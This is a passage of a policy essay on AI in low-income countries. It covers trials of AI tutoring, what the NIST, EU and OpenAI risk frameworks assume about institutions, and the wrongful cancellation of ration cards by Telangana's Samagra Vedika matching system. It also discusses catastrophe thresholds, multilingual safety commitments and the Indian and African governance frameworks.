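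*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which combines trials of generative AI in mathematics, also suggests that the effect depends heavily on the role AI plays. It estimates an effect of 0.68 SD when AI supplements normal lessons, 0.21 SD when pupils use it on its own and 0.09 SD when it replaces a teacher. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between the trials could explain some of the gap. But they are a reason for caution about using the results from Ghana, where pupils kept their normal lessons, to justify hiring fewer teachers.

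The trials so far don't show that AI tutoring generally helps more in poor countries. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without access to AI. Those with access scored 0.28 SD higher right afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, even though everyone could use the internet and an excellent college library. The later gain is close to the 0.23 SD gain in Nigeria. The two figures are hard to compare because one covers a single study session and the other six weeks of English, but students who have good alternatives to AI can clearly still gain this much from it.

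AI doesn't always help people whose alternative is weak. The Kenyan owners' alternative was a set of guides that the researchers expected to have little effect, and AI still didn't improve the average business. Kenyan entrepreneurs had helped to shape the AI adviser, so the trial also shows the limits of local adaptation. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils used general commercial products, and the adaptation was mostly in how teachers ran the sessions. Of the three AI tutors, only Rori came close to being built for schools with few resources, and its trial had no group using a general chatbot, so it can't show whether a purpose-built tool works better.

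Scarce expertise can also make AI harder to use well. In *Weekly links May 1*, McKenzie (2026) summarises economist Dan Björkegren's argument that current AI tools need substantial human guidance. Firms in rich countries can ask their knowledge workers to build AI into their jobs, but those workers are scarce in low-income countries. A village without an accountant may therefore have the most to gain from AI bookkeeping advice but nobody who would notice a serious mistake in it. Whether a lack of experts raises or lowers the benefit of AI probably depends on how easily ordinary users can spot bad advice. Pupils can often check a maths answer, for example, but a shopkeeper may not learn for months that a discount was a mistake.

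Separating the three explanations would take a trial with at least four groups: normal lessons, extra lessons with a teacher, the same extra lessons with a general chatbot, and the same with a locally adapted one. Comparing each group with the one before it would show what the extra teaching, the chatbot and the adaptation each add. In a related proposal, *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, suggests that trials of the best available model should include another group with a version that a government could realistically provide, such as a cheaper model or one that runs on most phones.

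The alternative that an AI tool is compared with will also change as AI spreads. CGD found that registered AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models to appear. During that time, pupils in a comparison group may start using a free chatbot at home. The trial would then measure the benefit of the school's AI tutor over the free chatbot. That benefit could be close to zero even if both groups were learning much more than they would without AI.

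## Risk frameworks and the institutions they assume

If a school's chatbot teaches the wrong method or a clinic's software misses a disease, somebody has to notice, stop the harm and put it right. Risk frameworks set out who should do this and how. The best-known ones come from the United States and Europe, where drafters could assume that many of the necessary institutions already existed.

### What three frameworks need

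The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and suits any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what the system does and whom it could affect), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results and respond when something goes wrong).

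The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, which include deciding who gets public benefits. The company that builds a high-risk system must test and document it, and the organisation that uses it must appoint trained people to oversee it. According to the World Bank, the EU has postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into other products. Kazakhstan, South Korea and Viet Nam have already copied this approach in laws with similar tiers of risk, although the EU has not yet enforced most of its own high-risk duties.

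OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy for the company's most capable ("frontier") models. The April 2025 version tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. The company tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

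| What has to exist | NIST framework | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable organisation in charge | Each organisation names who is responsible | The builder and the deployer have separate legal duties | OpenAI |
| Good records | A list of AI systems and their test results | Technical documents and automatic logs | Internal reports on abilities and safeguards |
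| Trained overseers | Staff with training in AI risk | People with the competence and authority to overrule the system | Testers and an internal advisory group |
| A funded regulator | None | National authorities with enough money and staff | None; the company's leaders decide |
| Incident reports | The organisation tracks errors and tells those affected | The builder reports serious incidents to the authorities | The company monitors misuse |
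| A way to complain | People can report problems and appeal against results | People can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation | Employees can raise concerns |

OpenAI's policy depends least on institutions in the user's country, because the company can test a model once and change it for everyone, but it also covers the fewest harms. The EU AI Act covers far more, but it works only where everything in the table's six rows is in place. The NIST framework needs no regulator, though US law can give companies a reason to follow it. The World Bank notes that Texas lets companies use compliance with the framework as a defence against liability. Such a defence gives companies little reason to comply in a country where nobody is likely to bring a case against them.

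### Survey evidence on the institutions

For its 2026 report, the World Bank sent a survey on AI in government to authorities in 129 economies. The central digital agencies of 57 answered the main questionnaire, including 24 in low- and lower-middle-income economies. Of those 24 governments, 80% had either no way to evaluate how well their AI performed or only basic measures, such as counting how often people used it. More than half of the agencies surveyed had no measures at all. Governments with a working digital agency were probably more likely to reply, so the situation in economies that did not reply may be worse.

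Trained overseers are also scarce. In the poorer group, 17% had formal guidelines on civil servants' use of generative AI, compared with 54% of the richer group. In a separate survey of 560 judges and other court workers in 96 countries, which the World Bank cites, 44% had used AI in their work and 9% had received guidance on it. A court may therefore be a deployer without knowing it. Deployers can be even harder to identify in the informal economy, where a trader who screens customers with a phone chatbot may not appear on any business register.

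Most countries have at least some relevant law. Almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database have a data protection law, though only 43 require organisations to tell people when a machine has made a decision about them. Enforcement is much weaker. In low-income countries, 43% of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries.

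But rich countries don't always have the institutions either. When the World Bank assessed 53 economies, enforcement of data protection fell below its minimum standard in every income group. Italy fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, but has not collected the money or got the company to delete the data. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that British regulators lacked AI skills and did not coordinate well.

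Some regulators in poorer countries have acted quickly with the laws they had. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises. In January 2026 the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people had used it to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. It lifted the ban five days later, after xAI added safeguards. Both cases involved a well-known foreign company offering one visible product. Regulators have a much harder time stopping their own government, which often funds them.

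The frameworks also assume that people can wait for a complaint to be resolved, which may take months. Someone who has lost a job or a benefit needs something to live on in the meantime. The World Bank reports that three in four people in low-income countries would receive no social protection benefits if they lost their job. In many low- and middle-income countries, 60% to 80% of workers are outside formal social insurance. An appeal that takes two years to restore a payment may be an adequate remedy for a family with savings, but it does little for a family that has gone hungry while waiting.

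### How Samagra Vedika took away ration cards

In the southern Indian state of Telangana, poor families need a ration card to buy subsidised grain. Families that own a car, or have a member with a regular job, do not qualify. In 2016 the state began checking these rules with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera, describes how officials refused a card to the family of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. The system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

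Amnesty International (2024) explains the technique behind such matches, called entity resolution. The databases have no shared identifier, and clerks spell the same name in different ways. A rule that demanded identical spelling would miss many true matches, so the software works in three stages:

1. It cleans the records and groups those that might belong to the same person, which saves comparing every possible pair.
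2. It scores each pair on how similar the names, addresses and dates of birth are, and predicts whether they match.
3. It clusters the matching records into one profile.

A loose matching standard in the second stage links records that spell one man's name differently, but it can also link the records of two men with similar names. A strict standard avoids that error but lets more ineligible families through.

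Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without notifying the holders. That total doesn't measure the algorithm's errors, because some cancellations came before the system and others had different causes. Better evidence comes from a recheck that India's Supreme Court ordered in April 2022. By July, 491,899 families had applied. Officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

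The Pulitzer Center treats 7.5% as a minimum for wrongful cancellations, but the true share could be higher or lower. It could be lower because about three-quarters of the families who lost cards had not applied, and those who knew they were ineligible had little reason to. Some of the approved families may also have become poor after losing their card. The share could be higher because officials can reject an eligible family twice. When Bee proved that the car belonged to someone else, they accepted this but then refused her because of her income, although it was below the limit.

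The state had said that the system assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. Even if that is true, a much larger share of cancellations can be wrong, because that share also depends on how many families are ineligible. Suppose a system checks a million families, wrongly flags 1% of those who are eligible and catches 90% of those who are not.

| Ineligible families | Correct cancellations | Wrong cancellations | Share of cancellations that are wrong |
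|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |

The software is equally accurate in both rows. According to Amnesty International, several other Indian states, including Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, are copying Telangana's model. A test in one state would not let the others predict what share of their own cancellations would be wrong.

The next table takes Bee's case through the safeguards that the frameworks call for.

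| Safeguard | What it could have caught | Did it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing before use | How often the system confuses people with similar names | The state says its departments found very high accuracy, but it has published no data that others can check |
| An official who can overrule the system | A home visit would have shown that the family had no car | Yes on paper, but officials trusted the algorithm |
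| Notice and a reason before the decision | Bee could have disputed the car at once | No |
| An appeal | The car's real owner | She could reapply, but had to find the evidence herself |
| An outside audit | A pattern of similar errors | No; the state refused to release the source code |
| A court | Wrongful cancellations across the state | Yes, about six years after the first ones |

The cheapest remedy would have been a letter giving the car's registration number, which would have let Bee show that the car wasn't her husband's. She eventually found the number and the owner with the help of a local charity. The state could also have kept supplying grain until it had settled the dispute.

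The official's power to overrule the system is more troubling, because this safeguard did exist. A reviewer with a checklist could have ticked "human oversight" for Telangana. But officials had to supply reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with the algorithm. The EU AI Act would very probably class such a system as high-risk. It requires overseers to understand that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, but training would not have removed the extra paperwork for disagreeing. OpenAI's framework would not apply, since Samagra Vedika is neither a frontier model nor a weapon.

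Outside scrutiny took unusual persistence. The state's technology department rejected a request for the source code, saying that the private developer, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year on an audit but could not complete it without access to the software. Its *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) blames a "regulatory vacuum" as well as the secrecy. The activist SQ Masood won the recheck only after the state's High Court refused to hear his petition, as The News Minute's *SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports (19 lakh is 1.9 million). Bee was still waiting in January 2024. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) found that the state was using the same technology to decide on new applications.

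An Indian company built this system for an Indian state, but developing it locally did not make up for the lack of working institutions. Rich countries make similar mistakes. In the Netherlands, false accusations of child-benefit fraud, driven partly by an algorithm, affected 26,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal, whereas Telangana's officials kept defending their system.

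The case also shows why records of AI incidents are a poor guide to where harm happens. Public incident databases rely heavily on English-language news, and the OECD built its incident monitor on a collection of English articles. Telangana has an active English-language press, a right-to-information law and activists who can take cases to the Supreme Court. If a similar system cut off families in rural Mali, a report on local radio in Bambara would probably never enter such a database. The databases may also count a single bad chatbot reply and the loss of grain by 15,471 families as one entry each.

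### A billion dollars in rich and poor countries

Legislators and companies also need to decide which harms are large enough to matter. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risks". It defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

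Unlike the limit on deaths, the limit on property does not count everyone equally. Suppose such an attack permanently wipes out each victim's savings, equal to one year of average national income. The table uses the World Bank's current income boundaries, so the low-income figure is the highest possible and the high-income figure is the lowest possible.

| | Low-income country | High-income country |
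|---|---|---|
| Savings lost per person | $1,175 | $14,375 |
| Total loss for 500,000 people | $0.59 billion | $7.19 billion |
| Victims needed to exceed $1 billion | about 851,000 | about 70,000 |

Half a million people lose a year's income in each country, but only the loss in the high-income country counts as catastrophic. The loss in the low-income country would count only if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured as a result. That may be more likely where people have no insurance, but it would be hard to trace deaths from hunger or untreated illness to a cyberattack months earlier.

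Lost wages do not count as property in either country, so if AI put a million call centre workers out of a job, the damage under SB 53's definition of catastrophe would be zero. The law was never meant to cover unemployment, but a government elsewhere that borrowed its definition would leave out one of the losses it may fear most.

OpenAI's policy counts economic damage more broadly but sets a much higher limit, "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, the limit is more than a fifth of the combined annual income of all low-income countries, which is at most about $905 billion (0.77 billion people × $1,175).

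These limits probably let few dangerous models through, because developers sell the same model worldwide, and a model that could empty half a million accounts in Mali could probably do more than $1 billion of damage in a richer country. The limits matter more for attacks on systems that only poor countries use, and for deciding afterwards which incidents were serious. A legislator could avoid the problem by counting people instead of dollars, for example by setting the limit at 100,000 people who each lose three months' income.

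### Who should worry about frontier risks?

In the foreword to the 2026 report, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. He thinks the more urgent danger for them is missing another technological revolution. AI summits have moved in a similar direction, from existential risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the practical effects of AI in New Delhi in 2026, as Singh, Ranjan and colleagues describe in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

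There is a good case for Gill's advice. A data protection office with a handful of staff cannot test a frontier model, and the government of Malawi has little influence over what companies in California build. If its officials work on extinction scenarios, they have less time to deal with wrongly cancelled benefits, a harm that is already happening.

However, the report that Gill introduces also gives reasons to disagree. Its chapter on regulation warns that AI-driven phishing and deepfakes spread quickly in developing countries because their cybersecurity and law enforcement are weak, and it recommends putting safeguards in place before harm is widespread. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar warning about countries with weak controls on biological materials. Because both computer and biological viruses cross borders, a country can suffer from a frontier model that it did not help build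 and that few of its citizens use.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "frontier risk" as one subject. Gill's sentence is about AI ending humanity, and his critics can accept that Malawi should not set up a laboratory to study that. But Malawi can afford to back up hospital records, update government software and control access to dangerous pathogens, and no rich country can do these things for it. These measures also protect against ordinary criminals and natural outbreaks, so delaying them until rich countries settle their debate would be a mistake even if the most alarming forecasts are wrong.

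The advice also risks leaving poorer countries out of rule-making. According to a 2024 United Nations count cited by the World Bank, 118 countries, most of them developing, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. If poorer countries leave frontier risks to rich ones, rich countries will also decide the limits, which languages to test in and what counts as a serious incident. Joining the discussions about these rules takes far fewer people than testing models does.

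### What companies promised in New Delhi

Testing in more languages was one of the few frontier issues on which the New Delhi summit produced a specific promise. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), leading AI companies and Indian developers made two main promises: to improve understanding of how people use AI, so as to inform policy on jobs and other issues, and to support evaluations in more languages and local contexts.

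The second promise's requirements are less clear. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it a clear but nonbinding requirement that companies test their models in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum describes it more weakly, as recognising the need to strengthen models' abilities in other languages and to develop tests for neglected ones. A company could meet the weaker version by funding research, without publishing its models' refusal rates in languages such as Bengali.

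There is little public evidence of delivery so far. Five months after the summit, the Forum reported that most multilingual safety tests still cover only 10 to 20 languages. Its brief recommends ways to build better tests but includes no new results from its members. One widely used safety test, AILuminate, covers Chinese, English and French, and its makers plan to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Neither list includes an African language, and Anthropic's April results by language left out Swahili and Hausa.

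Progress would be easier to check if each company named its languages and a date, and published its results for each language. As things stand, a regulator in Nigeria can't use the commitments to find out whether a model is safe in Hausa, or to complain if it isn't.

### Frameworks written in India and Africa

India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Unlike the EU, India chose not to pass a general AI law for now and relies on existing laws and voluntary measures. The guidelines explicitly favour innovation over restraint, all else being equal. They also call for a method of assessing risk based on evidence of harm in India, whereas the EU AI Act starts from a list of high-risk uses that legislators drew up in advance.

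This approach suits a country with few specialist regulators, because officials can concentrate on harms that have occurred. But it depends even more than the European one on somebody recording those harms. The guidelines therefore propose a national database of AI incidents and ways for people to complain and get redress. A database that took reports directly from the public, in Indian languages, could include cases that English-language news misses.

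A complaints channel would have helped Bismillah Bee only if it could overrule the food department. Voluntary measures are weakest in cases like hers, where the deployer is the state and wants to show that it is catching fraud. The EU AI Act at least gives a regulator formal powers over public bodies. To prevent the same failure elsewhere, India would need to give a regulator similar powers or bar agencies from cancelling benefits without notice.

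The NIST framework and the EU AI Act focus mainly on what a finished system does to people, but the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License treats taking a community's data without compensation as a harm in itself. The licence, which the World Bank describes, sets terms for using data from African communities, such as recordings of their languages. Users in Africa and other developing regions may reuse and share the data there if they release any modified version under the same licence. Users elsewhere must also pay royalties or offer some other benefit.

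Someone still has to enforce the licence. A community can claim royalties only if it learns that a company trained a model on its recordings, and many developers do not disclose their training data. The community would then have to sue the company, quite possibly in a foreign court.
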